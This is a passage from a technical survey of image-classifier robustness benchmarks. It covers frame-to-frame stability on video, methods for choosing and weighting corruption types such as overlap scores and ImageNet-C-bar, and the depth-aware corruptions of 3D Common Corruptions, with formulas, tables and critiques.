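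The chance of a correct answer fell as the time between frames grew. According to Shankar and colleagues, the best of these networks lost about 3% when frames were up to 0.3 seconds apart, far less than the drops in pm-10. The main reason is that Gu and colleagues tested neighbors one distance at a time, while pm-10 takes the worst of about 20. If each of 20 neighbors failed independently 3% of the time, 46% of correct anchors would have at least one failing neighbor, and even a 1% failure rate would give 18%. For the fine-tuned ResNet-50 on YTBB-Robust, only 10% of correct anchors have a failing neighbor, so the failures are probably concentrated in a minority of clips.

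Gu and colleagues then applied ten synthetic changes to the anchors, each at five strengths. They counted video as an eleventh transformation and calculated how strongly the 24 networks' robustness scores were correlated across the transformations. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Synthetic change | Correlation with robustness on video |
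|---|---|
| Translation | 0.97 |
| Saturation | 0.96 |
| Hue | 0.95 |
| Brightness | 0.93 |
| Contrast | 0.77 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.65 |
| Shot noise | 0.59 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.50 |
| JPEG compression | 0.40 |
| Pixelation | −0.10 |

They conclude that small shifts and color changes can stand in for video when no suitable footage exists. But ImageNet-C's 15 main corruption types include only one of the four changes that tracked video best, brightness.

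The high correlations may, however, largely reflect the benefit of ImageNet training. The 12 networks pretrained on ImageNet were all more accurate than the 12 trained from scratch, and more accurate networks were also more robust to video, shifts and color changes. The correlations therefore don't show that making a network less sensitive to hue would also make it steadier on video.

The weak relationship with noise, blur and compression is consistent with a training experiment by Shankar and colleagues. They trained several ResNet-50s, each on images with one kind of corruption, such as Gaussian noise, defocus blur or JPEG compression. None had a smaller drop than the ordinary ResNet-50 on either video set.

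Adversarial training, which uses images altered by an attacker, made networks steadier across adjacent frames than ordinary networks of similar accuracy, but it also lowered accuracy in general. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) used the trend among ordinary networks to predict each network's pm-10 accuracy from its pm-0 accuracy. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, adversarially trained networks beat this prediction by an average of 6.7 points. But ResNet-50s trained this way averaged 8.5 points lower in pm-10 accuracy than those trained without it.

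### Blur, hidden objects, compression and missing labels

A prediction could change because a frame is harder to recognize. The main safeguard against this was human review, which removed visibly different frames. For the fine-tuned ResNet-152, the review reduced the drop from 16.2 points to 14.6 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and from 10.0 to 8.2 on YTBB-Robust, so most of the drop remained. Part of the reduction may have come from having fewer frames, since a worst-case score falls less when there are fewer chances to fail.

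The review can't remove every trace of motion blur or partial occlusion, where something hides part of the object. Reviewers rejected only significant changes in blur, and they could accept a frame with a slightly hidden leg or ear as similar. The researchers didn't measure how much of the remaining drop comes from such cases. Results from the networks trained on blurred images don't show this either, because those networks had seen Gaussian or defocus blur, not motion blur from a moving camera.

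Video compression was another possible cause of the prediction changes. A compressed video stores a few frames independently (i-frames) and builds the others from earlier frames (p-frames) or from both earlier and later ones (b-frames). Shankar and colleagues removed one frame type at a time.

| Frames used | Anchors left | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,109 | 14.6 |
| No i-frames | 1,104 | 14.4 |
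| No p-frames | 415 | 10.2 |
| No b-frames | 699 | 12.2 |

They conclude that differences in compression quality are not a significant cause. The table only partly supports this, because the drop shrank by almost a third without p-frames. Compression could explain this, but removing p-frames also removed many neighbors and more than half of the anchors. Removing the same number of frames at random would help separate the two explanations.

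Missing labels were a bigger problem in the YouTube collection, which has a label for only one object per frame. Reviewers added labels to 834 of the 2,030 accepted anchors. If a video shows a person on a horse but is labeled only "horse", a network that predicts "horse" and then "person" would appear to fail, although both predictions are correct. Shankar and colleagues accept any correct label, so this switch does not count as an error in pm-k. Gu and colleagues did no such review, so missing labels and visibly different frames may have made their networks look less stable than they were.

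Ten frames also cover different lengths of time in different videos. Frame rates in ImageNet-Vid range from 9 to 59 frames per second, so ten frames can last from 0.17 to 1.1 seconds. The drops were 14.0, 12.8 and 16.6 points at 25, 29 and 30 frames per second, the three most common rates, which cover 89% of the test set. Frame rate therefore doesn't explain the overall result, though it could affect individual clips.

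### Later tests of stability on video

*Self-supervised video pretraining yields robust and more human-aligned visual representations* (2022) used ImageNet-Vid-Robust to test a network that learned from video, and found larger gains than from training on stylized or attacked images. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, averaged pm-0 and pm-10 into one figure. This average can't show stability, because a network with 65% on both scores gets the same result as one with 80% and 50%. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, CLIP's ResNet-50 averaged 64.9% and a standard ResNet-50 averaged 60.1%, but with the transformer ViT-B/16, CLIP averaged 80.3% and the standard network 81.8%.

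Two studies examined networks that label every pixel instead of the whole image. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) measured how often the label at a given pixel changed between frames of drone video. For one network, labels changed at 30.25% of pixels in the raw frames and 26.24% after the researchers used depth and camera position to line up matching points, so camera movement accounted for only a small part of the changes. *Understanding Image2Video Domain Shift in Food Segmentation* (2026) found that accuracy on still images did not predict which networks would be most stable on videos of apples. The strong link between accuracy and stability that Gu and colleagues found may therefore not carry over to other tasks.

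Systems that run on live video can also smooth the output. For a traffic-sign classifier, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) proposes a vote over recent frames, weighted by the network's confidence. Once a label has enough support, the system locks it and changes it only on strong contrary evidence. This reduces flicker, but a wrong label, once locked, can last for many frames. Such an error would score well on flip rate but be a failure under pm-k.

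Dutson, Labiosa and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Video Models*, worked out how strongly training can reward stability before it becomes harmful. They tested image enhancement, depth estimation and similar tasks, not classification. Their training penalty for a clip of τ frames is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}\delta(\hat y_t,y_t)+\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{\tau-1}\delta(\hat y_t,\hat y_{t+1})$$

where $\hat y_t$ is the prediction for frame *t*, $y_t$ is the correct output, δ is the distance between two outputs, and λ is the weight on stability. Moving one prediction away from the truth by a distance *d* adds *d* to the first sum. It can bring that prediction closer to its two neighbors by at most *d* each, which saves at most 2λ*d*. If λ is below 1/2, a perfectly accurate network therefore has nothing to gain from smoothing its answers. If λ is above τ − 1, the lowest penalty comes from repeating the first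 prediction for the whole clip, however much the scene changes.

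## Which corruptions to include: MNIST-C, overlap scores and ImageNet-C-bar

A benchmark's average score depends on which corruption types it includes. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose ImageNet-C's types by hand, and almost half of them are kinds of noise or blur. Other researchers have since tried to choose types by explicit rules, such as avoiding those that test the same weakness or looking for ones unlike those already in use.

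### Four principles for MNIST-C

Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, applied 15 corruptions to the MNIST test set of handwritten digits. They began with 31 candidates from earlier research and chose among them by four principles:

- **Non-triviality:** the corruption lowers the accuracy of various networks.
- **Semantic invariance:** a person still sees the same digit.
- **Realism:** a network could plausibly meet the corruption in use.
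- **Breadth:** the types cover many kinds of change without repeating each other.

Seven of MNIST-C's 15 corruption types, including fog and glass blur, are adapted from ImageNet-C. The others include rotation, shifts, a vertical stripe of inverted pixels, and a Canny edge filter, which leaves only the digit's outlines. Each type has a single strength, which Mu and Gilmer set high enough to cause errors but low enough to keep the digit readable. They checked readability by eye.

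Whether a corruption is trivial depends on the network. A simple convolutional network got 99.2% of the clean digits right and lost less than 2 percentage points on five of the 15 corruptions, including brightness. But three networks trained to resist adversarial attacks got only 10% to 45% of the brightened digits right. If Mu and Gilmer had tested only the simple network, they might have dropped brightness as too easy.

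The realism principle is also open to argument. Mu and Gilmer count Canny edges as a physical modification, which is questionable because a software filter produces them. This classification matters because Canny edges and shifts together cause 55% of the simple network's errors on the suite. The published average accuracy of 91.2% includes the clean digits as a sixteenth test. The average over the 15 corruptions alone is 90.7%.

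Mu and Gilmer tested whether training on many corruptions would prepare a network for a new one. For each of the 31 candidates, they fine-tuned the simple network on the other 30 and tested it on the one left out. Average accuracy on the left-out corruption rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%, compared with 98.0% for a network trained on all 31.

The average gain is small, but accuracy on individual corruptions changed a lot in both directions. Accuracy on shifted digits rose from 56% to 87%, probably because some of the other candidates also move or stretch the digit. Accuracy on the inverted stripe fell from 91% to 75%. A benchmark with both rotation and shifts therefore partly tests the same ability twice. The stripe tests something that a model doesn't learn from training on the other 30 candidates.

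### A score for overlap

In *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici measure this kind of redundancy for each pair of corruptions. Two corruptions overlap if training on one also makes a network more robust to the other.

The score for corruptions $c_1$ and $c_2$ requires three networks of the same design. Network $m_1$ trains on a mixture of clean images and images with $c_1$, network $m_2$ does the same with $c_2$, and a standard network trains only on clean images. For each network *m* and corruption *c*, the robustness ratio $R^m_c$ is the share of its clean accuracy that the network keeps under the corruption. The overlap score is

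$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_2}}+\frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}$$

Each fraction compares the benefit of training on the other corruption with the benefit of training on the tested one. Here is an invented case:

| Network | Robustness ratio on $c_1$ | Robustness ratio on $c_2$ |
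|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $m_1$, trained on $c_1$ | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| $m_2$, trained on $c_2$ | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Training on $c_1$ gives a gain of 0.10 on $c_2$, a quarter of the 0.40 gain from training on $c_2$ itself. Training on $c_2$ gives a gain of 0.20 on $c_1$, half of the 0.40 gain from training on $c_1$ itself. The overlap is the average of 0.25 and 0.50, which is 0.375. It is 1 for identical corruptions and 0 when training on either one gives no gain on the other.

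Averaging the two directions can hide a relationship. If training on fog gave half the possible gain on contrast, but training on contrast caused an equal loss on fog, the score would be 0, the same as for two unrelated corruptions. The score also becomes unreliable when direct training barely helps, because the denominator is close to zero.

Scoring the overlap between all 105 pairs of ImageNet-C corruption types requires training only one network per type, plus the standard one, because researchers can test each network on every type. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici did this with two network designs on 100 ImageNet classes, which took two weeks on one graphics card. Both designs gave very similar overlap scores. The noises overlapped strongly with each other. Noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage fine detail, also overlapped substantially.

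### Balance and coverage

The overlap score can reveal two faults in a benchmark. A benchmark is unbalanced if its overall score follows robustness to some of its corruptions much more closely than robustness to others. It fails to cover a corruption if a network can be robust on the benchmark without being robust to that corruption.

To test ImageNet-C's balance, the researchers separated the eight corruption types with the most overlap (the three noises, the four blurs and pixelation) from the other seven. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with four networks trained by methods that improve ImageNet-C scores. The table gives corruption errors.

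| Training | Noise, blur and pixelation | Other seven types | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylized images and ordinary ones | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

AugMix blends several copies of an image, each altered in a simple way. ANT trains on noise from a second program that is trained to make the noise as harmful as possible. DeepAugment alters images as they pass through another network.

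DeepAugment improves by 22 points on noise, blur and pixelation but by only 10 on the other corruption types. The researchers call such uneven gains a direct consequence of ImageNet-C's imbalance, because developers judged their methods on that benchmark. That is plausible, but this kind of training may also work better against noise and blur.

Giving the two groups equal weight would change little, because they have almost the same number of corruption types. DeepAugment's average gain would be 16.0 points instead of about 16.4. ImageNet-C's omissions are a more serious problem.

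The researchers looked for gaps in ImageNet-C by computing overlap scores between new corruptions and all 15 of its types. Two new corruptions, border and obstruction, overlapped with none of the 15. Border covers the image's edges with a uniform band 10 to 45 pixels wide, and obstruction hides a randomly placed square 50 to 120 pixels across. DeepAugment raises ResNet-50's corruption error from 53 to 60 on borders and from 63 to 72 on obstructions. AugMix does slightly better than ordinary training on borders and equally well on obstructions, so improving ImageNet-C scores doesn't always worsen performance on these corruptions.

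The paper suggests adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it overlaps with none of those already there. Taken strictly, this rule would allow only one kind of noise. In a less strict follow-up, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, the same researchers (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) grouped 40 candidate corruptions into six categories by their patterns of overlap. Five were easy to name: spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artifacts and color distortions. The sixth was a mixture, which they expect would split if they added more candidates.

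Laugros and colleagues checked the categories on 21 networks that they hadn't used to sort the corruptions. Robustness to two corruptions from the same category had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for corruptions from different categories. They recommend using every category, with the same number of types from each and as many types as possible. Including several types per category is useful because even related corruptions don't damage exactly the same features. In their tests, such selections also predicted accuracy on real photographs better on average.

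### ImageNet-C-bar and unfamiliar corruptions

The rule against training on test corruptions still allows training on images that resemble them. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) started from this weakness in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on pictures made by overlaying shifted or otherwise moved copies of an image. These networks did much better on motion blur than an ordinary network, even though they weren't trained on motion blur, because overlaid copies of a shifted picture look blurred.

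To measure such resemblance, Mintun and colleagues represented each image transformation *t* by its average effect on a network's last hidden layer:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

Here $\hat f(x)$ is the list of numbers the layer produces for image *x*. Two transformations are similar if their average changes are close. The network was trained only with standard augmentation, so its features don't favor any of the methods under study.

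The researchers then trained CIFAR-10 networks with 512 combinations of nine simple alterations. For each combination, they measured the distance from a test corruption to the closest of 100,000 sampled training alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C, error tended to be lower when this distance was smaller, with a rank correlation above 0.6. The relationship was weak for brightness, pixelation and JPEG compression, so the distance is a useful but incomplete measure of how similar corruptions are.

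They used the same feature space to build ImageNet-C-bar (written with a bar over the C), a suite of corruptions far from those in ImageNet-C:

1. They adapted 30 new corruption types from image filters and noise patterns available online, each with ten strengths.
2. They sampled 100,000 possible benchmarks, each with ten types at five strengths. An ordinary network's average error on each benchmark had to be within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C.
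3. For every corruption in a possible benchmark, they measured the distance to the nearest ImageNet-C corruption.
4. They ranked the types by how much distance each contributed on average, repeated the procedure five times and kept the top ten.

The second step prevents the procedure from simply picking the most destructive images, since stronger distortions tend to move the features further. For the final ten corruption types, the researchers chose strengths that closely matched ImageNet-C's difficulty. An ordinary ResNet-50 has an average error of 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on ImageNet-C-bar.

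The ten types include a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, concentric waves, sparkles, and distortion like that of light passing through water. A separate selection for CIFAR-10 shared only five of these types. Whether a corruption counts as unfamiliar therefore depends partly on the images and on the network used to measure distance.

Mintun and colleagues fixed the selection method before looking at how different data augmentations performed on the new suite. The table gives average errors for ResNet-50. Patch Gaussian adds noise to a square part of each training image.

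| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain over ordinary training, ImageNet-C | Gain, ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian are practically tied on ImageNet-C, but AugMix keeps 60% of its gain on the new corruptions, while Patch Gaussian keeps only about an eighth. This is probably because Patch Gaussian prepares a network mainly for noise, whereas AugMix's varied alterations resemble more kinds of corruption.

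The researchers also tested five networks that don't rely mainly on augmentation for their robustness, including one trained on Instagram pictures. Three had lower errors on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, and the other two had errors at most 1.1 points higher, so the result is not simply that ImageNet-C-bar is harder.

But ImageNet-C-bar's own results depend on which ten corruptions it includes. Without checkerboard and blue noise sample, the error would be 57.4% with ordinary training and 57.2% with Patch Gaussian. Patch Gaussian's gain would nearly disappear, and AutoAugment's would shrink to 0.1 points. AugMix would still be ahead, with an error of 54.3%.

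Blue noise sample is also a doubtful choice for a suite of unfamiliar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that it is conceptually similar to ImageNet-C's impulse noise and that the large distance they measured may be a failure of their method. Impulse noise adds bright pixels while blue noise sample adds dark ones, and this difference may affect distances in the feature space more than it should.

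One recommendation is to treat corruption types as a small dataset, using some types to develop a method and dissimilar ones for the final test. ImageNet-C's four extra types are too similar to its test types to serve as the development set.

Recent results show why a second suite is useful. The training method in *Suppress and Diversify* lowers the mCE of a network trained with AugMix from 72.8 to 68.1 on ImageNet-C but raises it from 74.8 to 75.4 on ImageNet-C-bar. The paper's average over four suites improves by 2.5 points. Two of the four use the same 15 ImageNet-C types on different photographs, so those types make up half of the average.

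### Grouping corruptions by cause

ImageNet-C's families mix appearance with origin, since "blur" describes how a picture looks and "weather" describes where the problem comes from. In their 2026 taxonomy, Becker and colleagues separate the two. They classify each corruption by its visible effect and by the stage at which it enters the image:

| Stage | Examples of faults | Main types in ImageNet-C |
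|---|---|---|
| Environment | Fog, snow | Snow, frost, fog |
| Sensor and optics | Poor focus, sensor noise | The noises and blurs |
| Image processing and compression | Wrong white balance, coarse compression | Contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression, elastic transformation |
| Transfer and system | Memory faults, damaged cables | None |

They move brightness from weather to a group for illumination and exposure. In all, they combine causes and effects into twelve groups.

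Becker and colleagues argue that causes matter because similar-looking corruptions can behave differently. An out-of-focus lens, a moving camera and smoothing software in the camera all blur a picture. But defocus blur depends on distance, motion blur has a direction, and software often smooths the whole picture evenly, so a network that handles one kind of blur may fail on another.

None of ImageNet-C's 15 types belongs to the taxonomy's group for system and transfer faults or to its group for objects and dirt that hide part of the view. The second gap matches the result from overlap scores, since the border and obstruction corruptions both hide part of the picture. When Becker and colleagues tested object detectors, faults in cameras and electronics caused some abrupt failures unlike those from the usual benchmark corruptions.

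Sorting by cause still requires judgment. Dirt on a lens could count as a problem of the environment or of the optics, and many real pictures have several faults at once. Becker and colleagues say they assign unclear cases by convention. Their grouping also doesn't determine how many corruption types each cause should have or how much each should count.

Grouping corruptions by cause and avoiding overlap can lead to different choices. *CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026) introduces a benchmark for programs that count people in photographs of crowds. Its 23 corruptions are divided into six families, mostly by where they arise between the scene and the program. The paper compares how much each corruption worsened the counts of 26 models on four collections of photographs. Pairs of corruptions from the same family had a median correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.51 for pairs from different families.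 The strongest correlation, 0.94, was between haze and lens flare, which belong to different families.

Some of this agreement probably comes from the photographs. One collection has very low clean errors, so most models show large relative losses on it whatever the corruption. Even so, haze and lens flare affected the models so similarly that a strict rule against overlap would drop one of them. Hasan and Peng kept both because haze arises in the scene and flare inside the lens, so they need different remedies. Keeping both makes sense for an engineer looking for the cause of a failure, but it gives extra weight to what is largely one weakness when the models are put in a single ranking.

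### Rare corruptions and common ones

For LAION-C, Li and colleagues gave up realism to get distortions that are new even to models trained on web images. The distortions also had to test useful abilities, such as recognizing an object from its overall shape. The six types include mosaics made of other pictures, stickers, bent vertical lines and a checkerboard of light and dark squares.

Images this strange could be impossible to classify, and low scores would then be little evidence of poor robustness. The LAION-C paper tested this by fine-tuning a large network on the same six distortions. The network's accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 25% to 67% on stickers, so the distorted images still contain much of the information needed to recognize the objects. LAION-C is therefore a reasonable test of how models handle unfamiliar images, but it can't replace a fog test for cameras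 that will often face fog.

The opposite approach is to choose corruptions that suit a particular use. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents DeepBench, in which a language model is given a description of the intended use and selects corruptions and their settings from a list. This is quick and probably gives a more relevant test than ImageNet-C for uses such as medical imaging. But the selection relies on the language model's guess about which faults are likely rather than on data about how often they occur, and two descriptions of the same hospital could produce different tests.

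### Equal weights, frequency or independence

The choice of corruption types is also a choice of weights. In a plain average, a family with three types counts three times as much as a family with one. An invented benchmark with three kinds of noise and one kind of fog shows how much this can matter:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Error on each kind of noise | 40% | 50% |
| Error on fog | 60% | 40% |
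| Average with equal weight for each type | 45% | 47.5% |
| Average with equal weight for noise and fog | 50% | 45% |
| Average if 90% of corrupted images are noisy | 42% | 49% |

Network A ranks higher when each corruption type has equal weight, and network B ranks higher when each family does. If most of the corrupted images in actual use are noisy, A is clearly better, even though the three kinds of noise test nearly the same ability.

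When choosing a classifier for a known use, the best starting point is to weight each corruption by how often it occurs, because the weighted error is then the expected share of mistakes. This requires records of which corruptions occur in that use. A rare corruption may deserve extra weight if mistakes under it are dangerous, as heavy snow might for a driver-assistance system.

When a benchmark compares training methods in general, no single application determines how often each corruption should be expected. It is then better to choose corruptions that are independent, so that a method that only reduces sensitivity to noise doesn't get credit for it three times. Independence is hard to establish, though, because overlap scores depend on the candidate corruptions and the training procedure, and corruptions that were unrelated for earlier networks may overlap for new kinds.

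Weighting every corruption type equally is simple and keeps new results comparable with old ones, which is a good reason to keep reporting equally weighted scores for ImageNet-C. But equal weighting isn't neutral, since adding a fourth kind of noise would change the score without testing much that is new. No weighting of ImageNet-C's 15 types can measure how well a network handles a picture with a corner covered.

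## 3D Common Corruptions: distortions that follow scene geometry

ImageNet-C applies corruptions without accounting for depth, so fog and motion blur affect near and far objects alike. In *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) argue that such images are unlikely to occur in the real world. Real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones, while sideways camera motion blurs them less. Their suite, 3D Common Corruptions (3DCC), uses the scene's geometry to determine how each part of the image should change. A version for classifiers, ImageNet-3DCC, followed the same year.

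The criticism of motion blur applies when the camera changes position. If the camera only rotates, as when a hand tilts it slightly while pressing the button, near and far objects shift across the image by about the same amount, so blur that ignores depth is a reasonable approximation.

### Twenty corruptions and the inputs they need

Some of the 20 corruptions need only the photograph. Others also need a depth map, which gives the distance from the camera to whatever each pixel shows. The rest need a 3D mesh, which models the scene's surfaces, including those the camera can't see, as small flat pieces.

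| Type | Corruptions | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Low-light noise, ISO noise, color quantization | Image |
| Depth of field | Near focus, far focus | Image and depth map |
| Camera motion | XY-motion blur, Z-motion blur | Image and depth map |
| Video | Average bit rate (ABR) compression, constant rate factor (CRF) compression, bit error | Image and depth map |
| Weather | Fog 3D | Image and depth map |
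| Lighting | Flash, shadow, multi-illumination | 3D mesh |
| View changes | Field of view, camera roll, camera pitch, view jitter | 3D mesh or panoramic image |
| Semantics | Occlusion, scale | 3D mesh with labeled objects |

The noise group does not depend on scene geometry, but Kar and colleagues included it because these faults are common and ImageNet-C lacks them. Low-light noise darkens the picture before adding grain. ISO noise combines a fixed amount of photon noise with a varying amount of electronic noise. Color quantization reduces the number of shades.

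For the video group, the program turns one photograph into a short video by moving a virtual camera through the scene. It then compresses the video or damages its data, and keeps a single frame. ABR compression aims for a set amount of data per second, while CRF compression aims for steady quality.

Given a 3D mesh of a scene, the graphics program Blender can add lamps or move the camera. Moving the camera behind a plant, for example, can hide part of a fridge. The amount hidden can be varied smoothly to show where a network starts to fail. One network that outlines objects handled the fridge equally well until about half of it was hidden, but its results for a couch worsened steadily from the start.

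### Focus blur in layers

A camera lens focuses at one distance, and everything nearer or farther comes out blurred. ImageNet-C's defocus blur ignores this and blurs the whole scene equally. The 3D version works in four steps:

1. Divide the scene into layers by depth.
2. Choose the near part (near focus) or the far part (far focus) to keep sharp.
3. Use a camera model to compute how much to blur each layer, given its distance from the sharp part.
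4. Blur the layers and stack them again, letting their softened edges mix with what lies behind.

With an ordinary lens, the width of the blur is roughly proportional to

$$\left|\frac{1}{d}-\frac{1}{d_f}\right|$$

where *d* is the distance to the object and $d_f$ is the distance in focus. If the lens focuses at 2 meters, this comes to 0.25 for an object at 4 meters and 0.45 for one at 20 meters. Blur therefore grows quickly just behind the sharp part and then levels off.

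The extra realism adds little computing time. Applying 3D defocus blur to a batch of 128 images at 224×224 pixels took 0.87 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 0.54 seconds for the flat version.

### Motion blur from a cloud of points

A photograph taken while the camera moves is a blend of slightly different views. To imitate this, the program has to work out what the camera would have seen from places where it never was:

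1. Use the depth map to place every pixel as a colored point in space. The result is a point cloud.
2. Choose a path for the camera.
3. Draw the points as they would appear from several positions along the path.
4. Fill the gaps. When the camera moves, it looks past the edges of near objects at background that the original photograph doesn't show. An inpainting network, which invents plausible content for missing areas, fills these holes.
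5. Blend the views into one picture.

When a camera moves sideways, near points shift farther across the picture than distant ones, an effect called parallax. If the camera moves by a distance *b*, a point at depth *d* shifts by *Fb*/*d* pixels, where *F* is the focal length in pixels. With *F* = 200 and a movement of 5 centimeters, an object 1 meter away smears over 10 pixels and one 10 meters away over 1 pixel.

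XY-motion blur simulates a camera moving mainly sideways or up and down, and Z-motion blur simulates one moving mainly forward or backward. Z-motion blur resembles ImageNet-C's zoom blur, except that zoom blur enlarges near and far objects by the same factor.

### Fog that thickens with distance

Fog does two things to a picture. It scatters away part of the light from each object, and it adds light of its own. The standard optical model, which Kar and colleagues use, has a term for each:

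$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,\big(1-t(x)\big),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

Here *R*(*x*) is the clean image at pixel *x*, *I*(*x*) is the foggy one, *A* is the light of the fog, and *t*(*x*) is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. This share depends on the distance *d*(*x*) and the attenuation coefficient β, which sets how thick the fog is.

Suppose β is 0.1 per meter. Then $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%, of the light from an object 5 meters away arrives. At 20 meters, only $e^{-2}$, or 14%, arrives, and the fog color makes up the other 86% of the pixel's weighted average. Differences in brightness shrink by the same factor. If a zebra's light and dark stripes differ by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the difference falls to 0.30 at 5 meters and 0.07 at 20.

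ImageNet-C's fog is a special case of the first equation. It replaces *t*(*x*) with a fixed weight for the photograph, 40% at level 1 and 25% at level 5, and replaces *A* with a random patchy map. With β at 0.1, this amounts to placing the whole scene about 9 meters away at level 1 and 14 meters away at level 5. The patchiness is realistic, though, and the 3D version lacks it because the exponential formula assumes equally thick fog everywhere. Real fog can vary with both distance and patchiness, and neither program models both.

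β and distance affect the fog only through their product. If a depth estimate puts everything in a scene at twice its true distance, halving β gives exactly the right fog. Errors in relative distance do more harm because no choice of β can correct them.

### Matching severity by structural similarity

A 3D corruption could look harder than its flat counterpart merely because its designers made it stronger. To prevent this, Kar and colleagues matched the two suites by structural similarity (SSIM), a measure that Zhou Wang, Alan Bovik and two co-authors published in 2004. In its usual form, it compares small windows *x* and *y* taken from the same place in two pictures:

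$$\text{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

The μ's are the windows' average brightness, the σ²'s are their variances, and $\sigma_{xy}$ is their covariance, which is high when both windows are light and dark in the same places. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ keep the fraction stable when the other terms are near zero. The picture's score is the average over all windows, and identical pictures score 1.

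Kar and colleagues matched the corruption levels using 16,000 test images from Taskonomy, a collection of scanned indoor scenes. Where a corruption has a direct 2D counterpart, as motion blur does, they set each of its five levels so that the average SSIM over all the images equaled the average for the same level of the 2D version. For the others, they chose settings that grew stronger with each level within a similar SSIM range. These two methods produced about 1.1 million images across 14 corruptions. The view changes and semantic corruptions have no matched levels because they change the scene itself, so Kar and colleagues rendered 32,000 images for them with smoothly varying settings.

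Because the suites are matched, 3D motion blur doesn't alter images more than flat motion blur at the same level, at least on average and as measured by SSIM. So if a network does worse on the 3D version, a larger average change in the images, by that measure, isn't the reason.

But corruptions with the same SSIM can differ in difficulty. If average brightness stays the same and the constants are negligible, halving a picture's contrast gives an SSIM of 2 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and adding noise with half the picture's variance gives 2 / (1 + 1.5) = 0.8. Doubling the contrast would restore the low-contrast picture almost perfectly, but no simple step would restore the noisy one.

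Two suites can match on average and still differ widely on a single photograph, because sideways camera motion badly blurs a nearby cup but barely affects a distant mountain. Matching each severity level to its 2D counterpart also carries over any uneven spacing between the 2D levels.

*Later Is Better* (Cha, Yoon and Lee, 2026) shows how much the difficulty can differ on ImageNet. It tests vision transformers that merge similar image patches to save computation. The table gives the level 5 accuracy of a small one, ViT-S, when it merges patches at an even rate through its layers.

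| ImageNet-C | Accuracy | Closest types in ImageNet-3DCC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 30.3% | Near focus | 63.0% |
| | | Far focus | 53.3% |
| Motion blur | 39.6% | XY-motion blur | 34.4% |
| Zoom blur | 30.8% | Z-motion blur | 35.4% |
| Fog | 44.5% | Fog 3D | 31.3% |

The gaps run in both directions and reach 33 points. Focus blur is much easier in 3D, presumably because part of the picture stays sharp. Near focus is easier than far focus, perhaps because the labeled object is usually in the foreground. Fog is 13 points harder in 3D. The 3D figures come from 5,000 images and the others from 50,000, but samples of that size can't produce such large gaps by chance. Either the match made on indoor scenes didn't carry over to ImageNet photographs, or corruptions with equal SSIM can still differ greatly in difficulty, and the table doesn't show which.

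As in ImageNet-C, different corruption types at the same severity level also vary in difficulty. DeiT-S, another small transformer in the same study, classified 15.5% of images correctly under level 5 bit errors and 59.8% under level 5 color quantization.

### Checks on realism and overlap

The case for 3DCC depends on its images being more realistic. Labeled photographs with real corruptions are scarce and expensive, so Kar and colleagues compared their focus blur with that of Adobe After Effects, a commercial visual-effects program. They took 200 images based on Hypersim, a set of computer-rendered indoor scenes with exact depth, and made near-focus and far-focus versions with both methods. A network then estimated surface normals, the direction each point on a surface faces. Its error is the average absolute difference between the estimated and true normals.

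The errors on the two programs' images had a correlation of 0.80. ImageNet-C's defocus blur and shot noise correlated much more weakly with the After Effects results. This is good evidence that the fast method makes a network fail on much the same scenes as After Effects does. However, the comparison covers only focus blur, and After Effects is also a simulation. The correlation also doesn't show that the errors are equally large, since it would stay the same if every error on one set doubled.

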